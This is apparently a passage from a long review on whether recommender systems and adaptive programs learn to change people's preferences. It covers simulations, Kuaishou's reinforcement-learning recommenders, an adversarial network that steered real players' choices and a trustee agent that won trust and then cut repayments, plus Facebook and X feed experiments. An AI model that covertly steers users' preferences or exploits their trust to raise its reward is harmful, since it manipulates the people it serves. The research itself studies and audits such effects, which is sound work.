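These scores come from a simulation in which the researchers could look up each user's true preferences. A company has only records of what people saw and chose. The researchers therefore trained a model on 7,500 such records, each covering ten choices, to infer preferences and predict how they would change. The model ranked the systems correctly but overestimated the score of the worst one, an unpenalised long-horizon system trained on simulated users. It estimated a total of 7.17, when the true total was 3.36.

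Carroll and colleagues state that they chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to change people, and that not every real setting will be like this. All three simulations therefore show that a system can learn to change its users if people respond in the assumed way, but they don't provide evidence about how often people respond that way.

### What Kuaishou's systems optimise

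The video platform Kuaishou has published unusually detailed accounts of how it uses reinforcement learning. Its best-known system is OneRec, a generative recommender mentioned earlier. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), by the company's OneRec Team, reports a week-long test on 5% of traffic in two apps with about 400 million daily users. Time spent rose by 0.54% in the main app and 1.24% in the Lite version. Nearly all the gain depended on the second model, which picks from OneRec's candidates.

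OneRec uses reinforcement learning, but it doesn't plan ahead in the way Russell's argument requires. During training, the model proposes 512 videos for a user, and a reward model scores each one on predicted actions such as likes and long views. Training then makes the model more likely to recommend the videos that scored above the group's average. The reward for a video doesn't include anything the user does next week, so the system resembles the first row of the ten-round table.

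The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a successor that learns from how long people watch. The model compares how long a user watches each video with how long they watch others of similar length, and counts the top quarter as successes and an explicit dislike as a failure. Time in the two apps rose by a further 0.467% and 0.741%. The team writes that its rules connect short-term viewing with long-term returns, but that the model doesn't yet optimise long-term value directly.

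A different Kuaishou system does count later rewards. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems*, set out to strengthen relationships between viewers and the people who make live streams. Viewers typically progress from clicking on a stream to following its author and then to sending paid virtual gifts. The system learns a value for each possible adjustment to an author's ranking score:

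value now = reward now + γ × best value at the next interaction

The reward is 1 when the viewer takes a target action, such as following the author or sending a gift. In simulated tests, a discount factor (γ) of 0.9 worked best, which gives a gift ten interactions away about 35% of the weight of a gift now. The system can therefore learn to promote a stream that earns little today because the viewer may become a paying fan later.

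Kuaishou tested it from July to October 2024 on the live-stream feed of its Kwai app, with more than 20 million people in the treatment group. Revenue rose by 38.64% (95% confidence interval 13.43% to 60.31%), but the number of people sending gifts in a week rose by only 5.37%. If gifts supplied all the revenue, the average giver spent about 32% more. The interval is wide for such a large sample, which suggests that a few heavy spenders had a large effect on the total.

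A version for short videos had much smaller effects. It increased watch time by 0.131%, daily time in the app by 0.083% and the share of users returning each week by 0.021%.

Of Kuaishou's published systems, this one most resembles the one in Russell's argument, but Li and colleagues report what people did and spent, not whether their preferences changed. The system could have produced the revenue figure by making viewers more attached to certain authors, by introducing them sooner to authors they would have liked anyway, or by showing them more authors who are good at asking for gifts.

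How companies select models could also create a longer horizon than any single model has. Kuaishou judges new versions partly by how many users come back. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2027), a paper for a conference in August 2027, reports that a newer version raised time in the app by 0.37% and the number of users retained on day seven by 0.19%. If engineers repeatedly keep the versions that retain the most people, they carry out a slow form of the copying step in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. This could favour a version that makes people more dependent on the app, even if its training rewards only the current video. Kuaishou's published tests can't show whether this has happened.

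### How to detect a learned change in preferences

Nobody has publicly shown a deployed recommender system learning to change people's preferences to raise its score. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much these systems manipulate preferences in practice, and Kuaishou's later reports don't measure it either. Researchers have steered real people's choices in laboratory tasks, but not with systems that run public feeds.

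An ordinary A/B test can't show whether people spend more time in an app because it suits them better or because they have changed to suit it. A company could learn more by showing both groups identical items for several weeks after the test ends and checking whether they still respond differently. Switching both groups to the same algorithm would not be enough, since it would give them different feeds based on their different histories.

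Such a follow-up could establish that a system changed people, but not that it learned to do so because changing them increased its reward. Establishing that would require the comparison in Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, with a system trained where recommendations don't affect preferences. Since no such setting exists, researchers would have to simulate one from real records, much as Carroll and colleagues did from simulated records. The result would depend on how well the simulated users matched the real ones.

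### Short horizons, penalties and the "natural" user

A system that optimises only for the next click has no incentive to sacrifice that click to change someone, but it can still change people by accident. In the ten-round example, a short-horizon system selects A at the start. Suppose, however, that the app occasionally shows S to test whether the person likes it. After three showings, her probability of clicking on S is 0.6, so the system switches to S and keeps showing it until the probability reaches 0.8. The long-horizon system would have produced the same result, although the short-horizon system did not plan it.

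Something similar may happen on a real platform. Kuaishou tested OneRec-V2 by using it for all of a test group's requests. Compared with the first OneRec, views of new videos with little viewing data fell by 44.7% in the main app and 36.7% in the Lite version. A measure called cluster density, which probably reflects how similar the recommended videos are, rose by 11.7% and 7.9%. The team called these trends concerning. If people come to like what they often see, a narrower selection could narrow their tastes, although the test measured only the selection.

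A short horizon can also be worse for users. Facebook's extra notifications, mentioned earlier, increased engagement at first but reduced it over a year. A system with a longer horizon could learn to send fewer.

Krueger and colleagues tried to keep the horizon short by regularly moving each learner to a different copy of the environment, so that another learner benefited from any change it had made. This worked in their simple tests but not in the simulated news feed.

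Penalties address changes a system causes by accident as well as those it learns to cause, but someone has to decide which changes to penalise. A penalty on every departure from a person's initial tastes would count against a feed that introduced her to jazz. Those initial tastes may also have come from an earlier feed. Kasirzadeh and Evans raise a related problem with rewarding a system according to a fixed model of the user. If she becomes interested in politics on her own, the system will keep treating her as uninterested.

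The "natural" baseline is meant to allow for such development. Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would compare each user with a version of her who could consider everything on the platform and choose freely. Since nobody can do that, they use random recommendations. But random recommendations also influence people. In the simulation, they gradually moved users towards the opposite side of the circle from where the other systems moved them. On a real platform, they would mostly show everyone whatever people upload most, which isn't obviously natural. The baseline is therefore more useful for detecting that a system is having an unusual effect than for judging what people ought to like.

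Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest another design, in which the part of the system that represents the user optimises only for immediate results, while parts that represent other groups, such as creators, optimise for the long term. But on Kuaishou's live streams, for example, creators benefit when viewers follow them and send gifts, so a system that optimises for creators' long-term income still has an incentive to change viewers.

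### Deliberate steering by an owner

The remedies above offer little protection if a platform's owner wants to change people's preferences for political or commercial reasons, because the owner can alter the system's goal. Sparr (2022) explored this possibility in a master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, by training systems on simulated users with rewards designed to encourage manipulation. Some systems were rewarded for polarising users politically and others for bringing them closer together. Sparr presents the work as a warning about future uses, and doesn't claim that anyone is doing this or that existing methods would make it possible.

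An owner can do simple steering without a long horizon or even reinforcement learning. In the ten-round example, an owner who wanted people to like S could add a bonus of 0.25 to its ranking score. A system that counts only the next click would then choose S immediately, since 0.3 plus 0.25 is more than A's 0.5. After three showings the owner could remove the bonus, and the system would keep choosing S because the person had become more likely to click on it than on A. Anyone who inspected the code after that would find an ordinary formula that ranks items by predicted clicks.

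Deliberate steering can also have aims that many people share. The rankers in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge were designed to make Americans less hostile to their political opponents, and they changed the feeds of only people who had joined a study. A platform could do the same to all its users without asking them.

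## Laboratory experiments in steering human choices

The simulations of long-horizon recommenders relied on assumptions about how people respond to what a system shows them. Laboratory experiments can test steering on real people, in games simple enough for researchers to record everything a player sees and does. Several of these experiments use a game from the Choice Engineering Competition, which Dan and Loewenstein announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019) to find out how well researchers could bias people's choices.

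A player chooses between two options 100 times. After each choice she learns whether it earned a one-cent reward, but not whether the other option would have. Before each choice, a hidden program puts a reward on one option, both or neither. The program is designed to get her to choose one particular option, the target, as often as possible. It must place exactly 25 rewards on each option, so it can't put rewards only on the target.

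But a reward counts towards the 25 even if nobody collects it. Suppose a player chooses the target 70 times and the alternative 30 times. If all 25 rewards for each option fall on rounds when she chooses the target, she collects all of the target's rewards and none of the alternative's. She is then rewarded 36% of the times she chooses the target and never when she chooses the alternative. The program has to predict her next choice to get close to this.

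### Training on an imitation of people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built a system that learned to steer people's choices without any instructions about human psychology. They trained it on an imitation of human players because training it on people would have taken far too many games.

The researchers built the imitation from the records of 484 people who had played without anyone trying to steer them. They used a recurrent neural network, which updates a running summary as each event arrives. It took in a player's last choice and the result of that choice, and predicted the next one. The researchers trained the network with log loss, and kept it small so that its predictions would be less likely to go wrong in situations the 484 players had rarely met.

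A second network, called the adversary, then played against the imitation. It earned a point whenever the imitation chose the target, and reinforcement learning trained it to maximise its points over the whole game.

Finally, 157 new people, recruited through Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, played against the adversary. The imitation now only tracked each person's choices and updated its summary, which the adversary used to place the next rewards. People chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from equal rewards. The adversary was less effective against people than against the imitation, which had chosen the target 76.4% of the time.

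In simulated games, the adversary often began by rewarding the target several times in a row. Once the player had come to prefer the target, the adversary used up the alternative's rewards in rounds when the player was unlikely to choose it. It also rewarded the target only occasionally, which saved rewards for later and had little effect on the player's preference. If the player chose the alternative, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often. Some simulated players tended to try the alternative once, find no reward and return immediately to the target. For them, the adversary placed a reward on the alternative in the next round, when they were unlikely to choose it.

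These tactics depend on how the player learns. The researchers also trained an adversary against Q-learning, the standard learning method in the simulations described earlier, and then tested each adversary against the learner the other had trained on. The table shows the share of choices that went to the target in simulated games.

| Adversary trained to steer | Against the imitation of people | Against an imitation of Q-learning |
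|---|---|---|
| People | 76.4% | 55.2% |
| Q-learning | 58.1% | 73.8% |

Dan and Loewenstein had found the same weakness in their own simulations. The target received 70% of choices when a program that adapted to each choice assumed the right model of the player, but only 52% when it assumed the wrong one. This kind of steering therefore needs an accurate model of how people respond, including in situations that the steering itself creates.

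### Causing mistakes and building trust

The same method worked in two other tasks. One tests whether people can stop themselves from responding. Over 350 rounds, people press the space bar when they see a common shape, such as an orange circle, but not when they see a rare one, such as a blue triangle. The rare shape appears in 10% of rounds. The adversary controlled only the timing of the rare shape and received no information about the person's responses.

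Dezfouli and colleagues trained the imitation on 770 people and tested the adversary on 139 others, who made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the rare shape appeared at random. The adversary moved more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people were more likely to press by mistake, but spread them out enough that people couldn't avoid errors by concentrating for one short stretch. The effect was small, about two extra errors in 350 rounds, but the adversary could control only when the rare shape appeared.

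The other task is a ten-round trust game. In each round, an investor receives 20 units of money, worth one cent each, and can send some of it to a trustee. The experimenter triples whatever the investor sends, and the trustee decides how much to give back. If the investor sends 10 units, the trustee receives 30. Returning 10 leaves each player with 20, while returning nothing leaves the investor with 10 and the trustee with 30.

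People played the investor and the adversary played the trustee. The researchers first recorded 232 people playing with a trustee that repaid at random, and used these games to train the model that imitated human players. They then trained one adversary to earn as much as possible and another to make the two players' total earnings equal.

The selfish version, tested on 209 people, repaid generously at first to win the investor's trust and then cut its repayments sharply. It returned nothing in the last round, when trust could no longer increase its earnings. It earned significantly more than the random trustee or the fair version.

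The fair version, tested on 155 people, significantly reduced the gap in earnings. It also began with high repayments when people invested little, but for a different reason. If the investor sends fewer than 5 units, the trustee ends the round with less than the investor even if it keeps everything it receives, so no repayment can make their earnings equal. The adversary therefore had to encourage larger investments first. Both versions influenced people without telling them their aims, and whether the investors gained or lost depended only on the goal the researchers had set.

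### Psychological intuition in the competition

Dan and Loewenstein wanted to know whether mathematical models could steer people better than psychological rules of thumb. Teams could submit either a fixed schedule of rewards or a program that adapted to each player, and the organisers tested the entries on 3,521 people.

The best entry was RaCaS, an adaptive program that needed no machine learning. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025, *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*) based it on a hunch that people like to find patterns. At first, every second choice of the target earned a reward, then every third, then every fourth, then every fifth. If the player tried the alternative, the pattern stopped until she had committed to the target again. The program placed the alternative's rewards at moments when the target was also due to produce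 a reward, and left any remaining ones until the end.

Players chose the target 69.8% of the time, almost exactly the share the neural network had achieved with its own players. A rule written by hand can apparently steer people in this game about as well as reinforcement learning. The advantage of reinforcement learning is that the same method worked in three different tasks without anyone having to devise a rule.

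Models did better among the fixed schedules. Technion UK (2025) reported that the most effective schedule came from CATIE, a model in which people follow recent averages and trends, repeat earlier choices and sometimes explore. This appears to refer only to fixed schedules, since RaCaS beat every other entry. However, *Behind RaCaS*, written by the overall winning team, reports that the team's best intuitive schedule reached about 64%, which was not significantly different from the result of the winning fixed schedule.

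RaCaS's steering cost the players money. They collected about 25 rewards on average, no more than they would have got by choosing at random, while people playing against the other entries collected about 29. Among RaCaS players, those who divided their choices fairly evenly earned 28 cents and the rest earned 24.6. The more often a player chose the target option, the less she learned about the alternative, so the program could more easily place rewards there without her finding them.

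Shani-Narkiss and colleagues' result is good evidence that the program worked, but weaker evidence for the theory behind it. They can't say whether players were attracted by the pattern itself, a feeling of control or the lower risk of an option they could predict. Players also found about three quarters of their rewards on the target side.

### A proposed test for steering

An outsider who saw only that the two options carried equal rewards would find nothing wrong with these games. George, Iyer and colleagues (*Attractor Inversion*, 2026) propose looking for signs of steering in the players' behaviour instead. They studied the two-option game and the space-bar task using networks with only four internal units. Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (*Characterizing attractor geometry in human decision making via low-dimensional RNNs*, 2024) had already used small networks to study how people make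 decisions.

The network is small enough to map. If the researchers repeatedly feed it the same event, such as choosing one option and getting no reward, its preference settles at a value called a fixed point. For that event, the fixed point was −0.24 in ordinary play and +1.11 under the adversary. If these are the log-odds of choosing the same option again, the probability rises from 44% to 75%. The steered players would then be returning to an option that keeps giving no reward, as one would expect after the adversary has taught them that rewards are only occasional.

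Two summaries of the work differ on whether steering reshapes the entire pattern of decisions or changes only certain parts. George and colleagues' figures support the narrower claim, because the fixed points for rewarded choices in the two-option game didn't change significantly.

The proposed audit would fit a small network to each user's records, find this fixed point and flag users whose fixed point lies outside the normal range. The fixed point before steering also predicted how susceptible a person would be, with a correlation of −0.60. About 36% of people resisted steering, and they had been nearly indifferent between the options beforehand. The same measurement could help an auditor protect vulnerable users or a manipulator find them.

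The audit is promising for games where researchers know what normal behaviour looks like. It would be much harder to use on a social media feed, where every user's record already reflects the platform's ranking and there may be no unsteered group to define the normal range. A flagged user may also have changed their behaviour for an innocent reason, such as finding a better option.

### Centaur, a general model of human choice

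Each of these imitations works for only one task, and Dezfouli and colleagues needed hundreds of participants to build each one. A model that could predict behaviour in any task would remove the need to recruit people for each new task. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known attempt at such a model, Centaur. It is a version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1, trained further on written records of 160 psychology experiments covering more than 60,000 people and 10 million choices.

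Centaur takes the instructions and what a participant has done so far, then gives a probability for each possible next response. Binz and colleagues compared it with Llama without the extra training and with specialised models from psychology. They report average log losses, which the table converts into the typical probability each model gave to the participant's actual response.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
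|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| A familiar game with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| A game with three options, after training on similar games with two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, a subject missing from the training data | 19% | 15% | none |

Centaur did better than its rivals in every row, but its accuracy in new tasks varied greatly. The reasoning problems were based on a law school admission test. If they had that test's usual five answers, random guessing would give each answer a 20% chance, and Centaur would have done no better than that at predicting people's right and wrong answers. The comparison in familiar experiments was also somewhat unfair to the specialised models, because Binz and colleagues gave each model one set of parameter values for everybody, whereas psychologists normally fit these models to each person.

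A model that predicts a person's next choice well may still not behave realistically over a whole game. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, illustrate this with a game in which one option gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, with the odds swapping halfway through. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will usually be right, because people seldom switch. But if that model plays the game by itself, it never adapts to the swap.

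When Namazova and colleagues let Centaur play this game using its own earlier choices, it adapted only weakly, and in some runs it kept choosing the option that no longer paid. Plain Llama predicted people's choices less accurately but adapted more realistically. Centaur also made far more errors than people in a card-sorting test that wasn't in its training data. In another game, people explored unfamiliar options more when they had more rounds left, but Centaur did not. However, Binz and colleagues had found that Centaur's scores and exploration were similar to people's in the same type of game.

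This matters for steering because an adversary learns from how the imitation reacts. If the imitation hardly reacts when an option stops giving rewards, the adversary will learn tactics that fail on people who do react. None of the researchers cited so far has used Centaur to train an adversary.

Other critics doubt that Centaur resembles a human mind. O'Grady (2025) reported in *Science* that it could recall far more digits than people can and gave superhuman reaction times. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, question whether it understands instructions. When they told it to choose option A, it reportedly kept giving the answers that fitted the original task. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) argues that Centaur reads about experiments and predicts how the story continues, rather than taking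 part in them.

These are strong objections to Centaur as a theory of the mind, but a company that wants to steer people needs only accurate predictions of how they will respond. Liu and Ding's result is a problem for steering too, because a model that ignores a change in the instructions may also ignore other changes. Centaur's base model dates from 2024, so newer models may do better.

### From two options to a feed

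The players had very little at stake. In the competition they received 40 cents for taking part and one cent for each reward, so they could gain only a few cents by exploring. They otherwise had no reason to care which option they chose. People deciding how to vote or whether to buy a car have their own opinions and can ask a friend, so there is no reason to expect a system to steer 70% of such decisions.

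The programs also controlled every reward in the game, and nothing else competed for the player's choice. A feed controls which posts a user sees, but not whether her friends reply or whether she finds a joke funny, and she can open another app. The players didn't know a program was designed to steer them. They were free to leave, but a game of 100 quick choices gave them little time to become bored or suspicious. A platform has to keep users for years, and users who feel cheated may not come back.

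Evidence from outside the laboratory also suggests smaller effects. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that put the average effect of nudges at 0.04 SD after correcting for the tendency to publish successes, compared with 1.16 SD for RaCaS. The comparison is loose because many nudges, such as a preselected option, don't adapt to each person's behaviour.

In some ways, though, a platform has an easier task than the programs did. It doesn't have to reward every option equally. It can learn from millions of real users instead of an imitation, and from months of behaviour instead of 100 choices. It can also hide an alternative more simply, by not showing it. A user who never sees posts about a subject can't discover that she would have liked them, much as the RaCaS players missed the rewards on the side they had stopped trying.

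The experiments measured what people chose while a program controlled the rewards. The researchers didn't then randomise the rewards to check whether people still favoured the target, so the results can't show whether steering had changed what people wanted.

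## Effects of feeds on emotions and political views

Experiments on real feeds have found much smaller effects than the laboratory games did, and their results conflict on whether feeds change political views at all.

### Facebook's experiment on emotions

For a week in January 2012, Facebook hid some posts from the feeds of 689,003 people without telling them. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. Software labelled a post positive if it contained at least one positive word and negative if it contained at least one negative word. One group saw fewer of their friends' positive posts and another saw fewer of the negative ones. Each of these posts had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden when the feed loaded, depending on the user. For two control groups, Facebook hid a similar share of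 posts at random.

The researchers then counted the emotional words in these people's own posts. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per 1,000 words, and 0.4 more negative ones. People who saw fewer negative posts used 0.7 fewer negative words per 1,000 and 0.6 more positive ones. The largest of these effects was 0.02 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of the control group to about its 51st percentile. Kramer and colleagues argued that even an effect of 0.001 standard deviations mattered at Facebook's size, because it would have changed hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day.

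People also wrote 3.3% fewer words when Facebook hid positive posts and 0.3% fewer when it hid negative ones. This was probably the more useful result for a company that wants its users to be active.

Kramer and colleagues concluded that emotions spread through the network, but they had counted only the emotional words in people's posts. In *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window*, Kross, Verduyn and colleagues (2019) tested this measure in four studies that asked young adults throughout the day how they felt. Participants' reported feelings and the number of emotional words in their Facebook posts did not predict each other. Ratings by people who read the posts and judged how emotional they were matched the reported feelings more closely, so the posts contained information about mood that the word count missed.

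Galen Panger, then a doctoral candidate at Berkeley, found another problem, which is that hiding positive posts raised the proportion of negative ones. About 47% of posts were positive and 22% negative. If Facebook hid half of the positive posts, the negative ones would make up about 29% of what remained, ignoring posts that were both. People may have written more negative words because they saw proportionally more of them, and they may have copied their friends' tone without feeling any worse. The experiment is good evidence that the tone of a feed slightly affects the tone in which people write, but weak evidence that it affects their moods.

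The public argument was mostly about consent. The researchers treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. Cornell University, where two of them had worked on the study, decided that its ethics rules didn't apply because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. In an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, Inder Verma, the editor of the journal that published the study, accepted that a private company didn't have to follow the US rules on human research, but worried that Facebook hadn't fully respected the principles of informed consent and the right to opt out. *Emotional Contagion*, in the textbook *Bit by Bit*, adds that no third party provided meaningful ethical oversight.

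### A reminder to vote

Facebook had already run a far larger experiment on the day of the 2010 US congressional elections. Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012) describe it in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*. About 60 million adults saw a message at the top of their feeds that encouraged them to vote, linked to information about polling places and offered an "I Voted" button. It also showed the faces of up to six friends who had already clicked the button. Another 611,044 people saw the message without the faces, and 613,096 saw no message.

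Bond and colleagues checked public voting records for 6.3 million of these people. Those who saw their friends' faces were 0.39 percentage points more likely to have voted than those who saw no message. The message without faces had no measurable effect. The study's standard error implies a 95% range of about 0.06 to 0.72 points. This is wide for a study of 61 million people because only 1% of them were in the control group and the researchers could match only about one person in ten to a voting record.

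The message also seemed to influence recipients' close friends, whose chance of voting rose by 0.22 percentage points for each close friend who received it. Bond and colleagues estimated that the message brought out 60,000 voters directly and another 280,000 through close friends. The second figure is less certain because, when the researchers randomly reshuffled who had received the message, chance alone often produced effects nearly as large as the 0.22-point rise. Of these chance effects, 95% fell between −0.18 and 0.17 points. Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment during the 2012 presidential election and reported further evidence in *Social influence and political mobilization*.

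In this experiment, unlike the one on emotions, users could see the message's aim and ignore it. Facebook also chose the recipients at random, so the message favoured neither party. A platform that predicted people's politics and reminded only one side to vote could help that side win a close election. Bond and colleagues point out that George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000.

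### Moving hostile posts up or down

Neither experiment tested whether a feed changes what people think of their political opponents. Milli and colleagues' audit found that Twitter's ranking amplified angry and partisan tweets, but it recorded only immediate reactions. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), which *Science* published in 2025 under a different title, tested whether seeing antidemocratic attitudes in a feed changes how people feel about their political opponents.

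During the 2024 election campaign, the researchers recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X. A browser extension sent each person's "For You" feed to a server, where a language model scored the political posts on eight features, including hostility towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it had at least four of the eight features. Such posts made up about a tenth of the feed before the researchers changed anything.

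After three days with unaltered feeds, the extension changed the feeds for a week. In one experiment, with 727 people, it moved hostile posts far down the treated group's feeds, so that group saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts that matched the user's politics, and treated users saw 23% more hostile posts than their control group. The table gives the effects on scales from 0 to 100.

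| Outcome | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked in the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger, asked in the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, asked in the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |

Either final shift in warmth would be weak evidence by itself. The 95% interval for the first, 0.15 to 4.06 points, only just excludes zero. The two shifts are more convincing together because they come from separate groups of people and go in opposite directions, as expected if hostile posts affect people's feelings. The researchers had also registered their plan in advance.

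About three quarters of the participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience. This makes it less likely that they were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. It also suggests that a platform could make its users feel warmer or colder towards their opponents without most of them noticing. The changes had no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts, though an experiment of this size could have missed a small effect.

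It is unknown how long the effects last, because the final survey took place the day after the experiment ended, with no later follow-up. Questions in the feed showed changes in anger and sadness, but the final survey showed no significant change in either, which Piccardi and colleagues take as a sign that the emotions passed quickly. However, the questions in the feed were about how people felt at that moment, while the survey was about how often they had felt various emotions on social media over the past week, so some of the difference may come from the wording.

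In Stray and colleagues' longer experiment, the rankers ran for months and narrowed the gap in warmth between the parties by 1.5 points. Participants felt warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own. The two experiments used different rankers and measures, but if the effect of a friendlier feed built up week after week, the change would probably have been much larger than the one Piccardi and colleagues found in seven days. A feed may instead shift people's feelings slightly and keep them there while it runs. Neither experiment tested what happens after the original ranking returns.

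### Which politicians Twitter amplified

A feed can also affect politics by showing one side more than the other. When Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it kept 1% of users worldwide on the chronological one as a control group. Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021), most of them at Twitter, used this group in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* to study tweets by legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. They defined amplification as:

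amplification = (share of ranked-feed users who saw the tweets ÷ share of chronological-feed users who saw them) − 1

If 20% of people with the ranked feed saw a party's tweets and 10% of the others did, the amplification was 100%.

Ranking amplified every major party studied. In six of the seven countries, it amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one, and in Germany the difference wasn't significant. The gap was largest in Canada, where ranking amplified the Conservatives by 167% and the Liberals by 43%. In Britain, it amplified the Conservatives by 176% and Labour by 112%. Contrary to what many people believe about such algorithms, parties on the far left and far right generally got less amplification than moderate ones.

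Individual politicians' amplification showed no significant link to their party. This is compatible with the result for whole parties, because a party's combined reach also depends on how much its politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose two politicians in a party have separate audiences of 100 people each in chronological feeds, and ranking increases each audience to 200, an amplification of 100%. If ranking adds different people for each politician, the party's combined reach grows from 200 to 400. If it adds the same 100 people for both, the combined reach grows only to 300. The right-wing parties' additional audiences may have overlapped less than those of other parties.

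The study doesn't show why the algorithm favoured the right, though Huszár and colleagues suggest it may be because parties use Twitter differently. Ranking probably has a larger effect than the study measured, because people with chronological feeds also saw tweets that others had found through the ranked feed and shared. But the study measured only what people saw, so it provides no evidence about their opinions.

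### Turning X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) measured users' opinions in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. X let users choose between an algorithmic feed, the default, and a chronological one, so the researchers didn't need the company's cooperation. They paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks in summer 2023, and 4,965 completed the final survey.

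The study split participants into two experiments by the feed they had already chosen. About half of the 1,206 people using the chronological feed switched the algorithm on, and about half of the 3,759 using the algorithmic feed switched it off. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between people who switched and people who started on the same feed and kept it.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
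|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shares Republicans' policy priorities, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the differences in the first column are statistically significant, and none in the second are. Gauthier and colleagues also combined every question about policy and current events into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 SD in a conservative direction on this index (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), enough to take someone from the middle of the comparison group to about its 55th percentile. Switching it off moved people only 0.02 SD, also in a conservative direction. This second estimate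 comes from three times as many people and is precise enough to rule out a 0.12 SD shift back in the liberal direction, so sample size alone doesn't explain the difference between the two experiments.

Neither switch changed which party participants identified with, the gap in how warmly they felt towards the parties, or how satisfied they were with their lives. The algorithm did change which issues they thought important and how they saw particular events.

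The researchers used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts in the algorithmic and chronological versions of some participants' feeds, to see what the algorithm was promoting. Posts in the algorithmic version had nearly five times as many likes on average. Conservative posts were about 20% more common than in the chronological version, and liberal posts were 3% more common. Posts from political activists appeared 27% more often, while posts from news organisations appeared 58% less often. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist interviewed for Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), thinks the increase in conservative posts was a by-product of ranking by engagement, because the most engaging political posts on X at that time happened to be conservative.

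Gauthier and colleagues attribute the lopsided result to the accounts people followed. The algorithm shows a user posts from conservative activists, she follows some of them, and their posts then stay in her feed even after she switches back to the chronological one. To check this, the researchers worked out what each person's chronological feed would contain at the end of the study. It would contain 60% more posts from conservative accounts for people who had switched the algorithm on than for people who had stayed on the chronological feed.

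The raw averages fit this explanation. Among people who stayed on the chronological feed, 33% had a negative view of Zelensky, compared with 41% of those who had switched the algorithm on and 41% of those who had used it all along. Opinions on the Trump investigations and on policy priorities followed roughly the same pattern. Within seven weeks, new users of the algorithm seem to have developed views similar to those of long-standing users, though the long-standing users had chosen their feed, or never changed it, and may have differed in other ways.

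The evidence about followed accounts is weaker than the evidence about opinions. The researchers could see which accounts 2,387 participants followed, but only 556 of these participants had started on the chronological feed. In a group that small, a difference of 3.7 percentage points in following a conservative account is about ten people. The experiment randomised feeds, not followed accounts, so it can't show that following activists changed anyone's opinions. Seven weeks of reading other posts the algorithm selected could have changed them directly.

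There are other reasons for caution. Only a quarter of the participants were in the experiment that found an effect, and the effect seems to come from Republicans and independents, with little change among Democrats. People who had sought out the chronological feed were older and better educated on average, and used X more. Adjusting for those differences didn't remove the contrast between switching the algorithm on and switching it off, but people who want control over their feeds may also react differently to losing it. Participants knew which feed they were on. For most of them, the researchers had only self-reports of whether they stayed on it, and 85% said they did so always or most of the time. In the smaller group whose feeds the researchers could check through the extension, 89% were on their assigned feed. X has since replaced the 2023 algorithm, so the size and even the direction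 of the effect may be different now.

### Experiments that found no change

Before this study, the best-known experiments had detected no effect on political attitudes. Meta worked with academics during the 2020 US election to change the feeds of consenting users on Facebook and Instagram. Andy Guess and colleagues, in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), moved people from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one. These users spent much less time on the platforms. Their feeds contained more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. But the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

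Other experiments in the project also had null results. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues reduced how much Facebook users saw from sources that shared their politics. Dartmouth's *Researchers Examine ‘Like-Minded Sources’ on Social Media* (2023) reports no measurable effect on the users' beliefs or attitudes. Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* reports that reducing reshared posts made no detectable difference either. The experiment that removed political advertisements, described earlier, was part of the same project.

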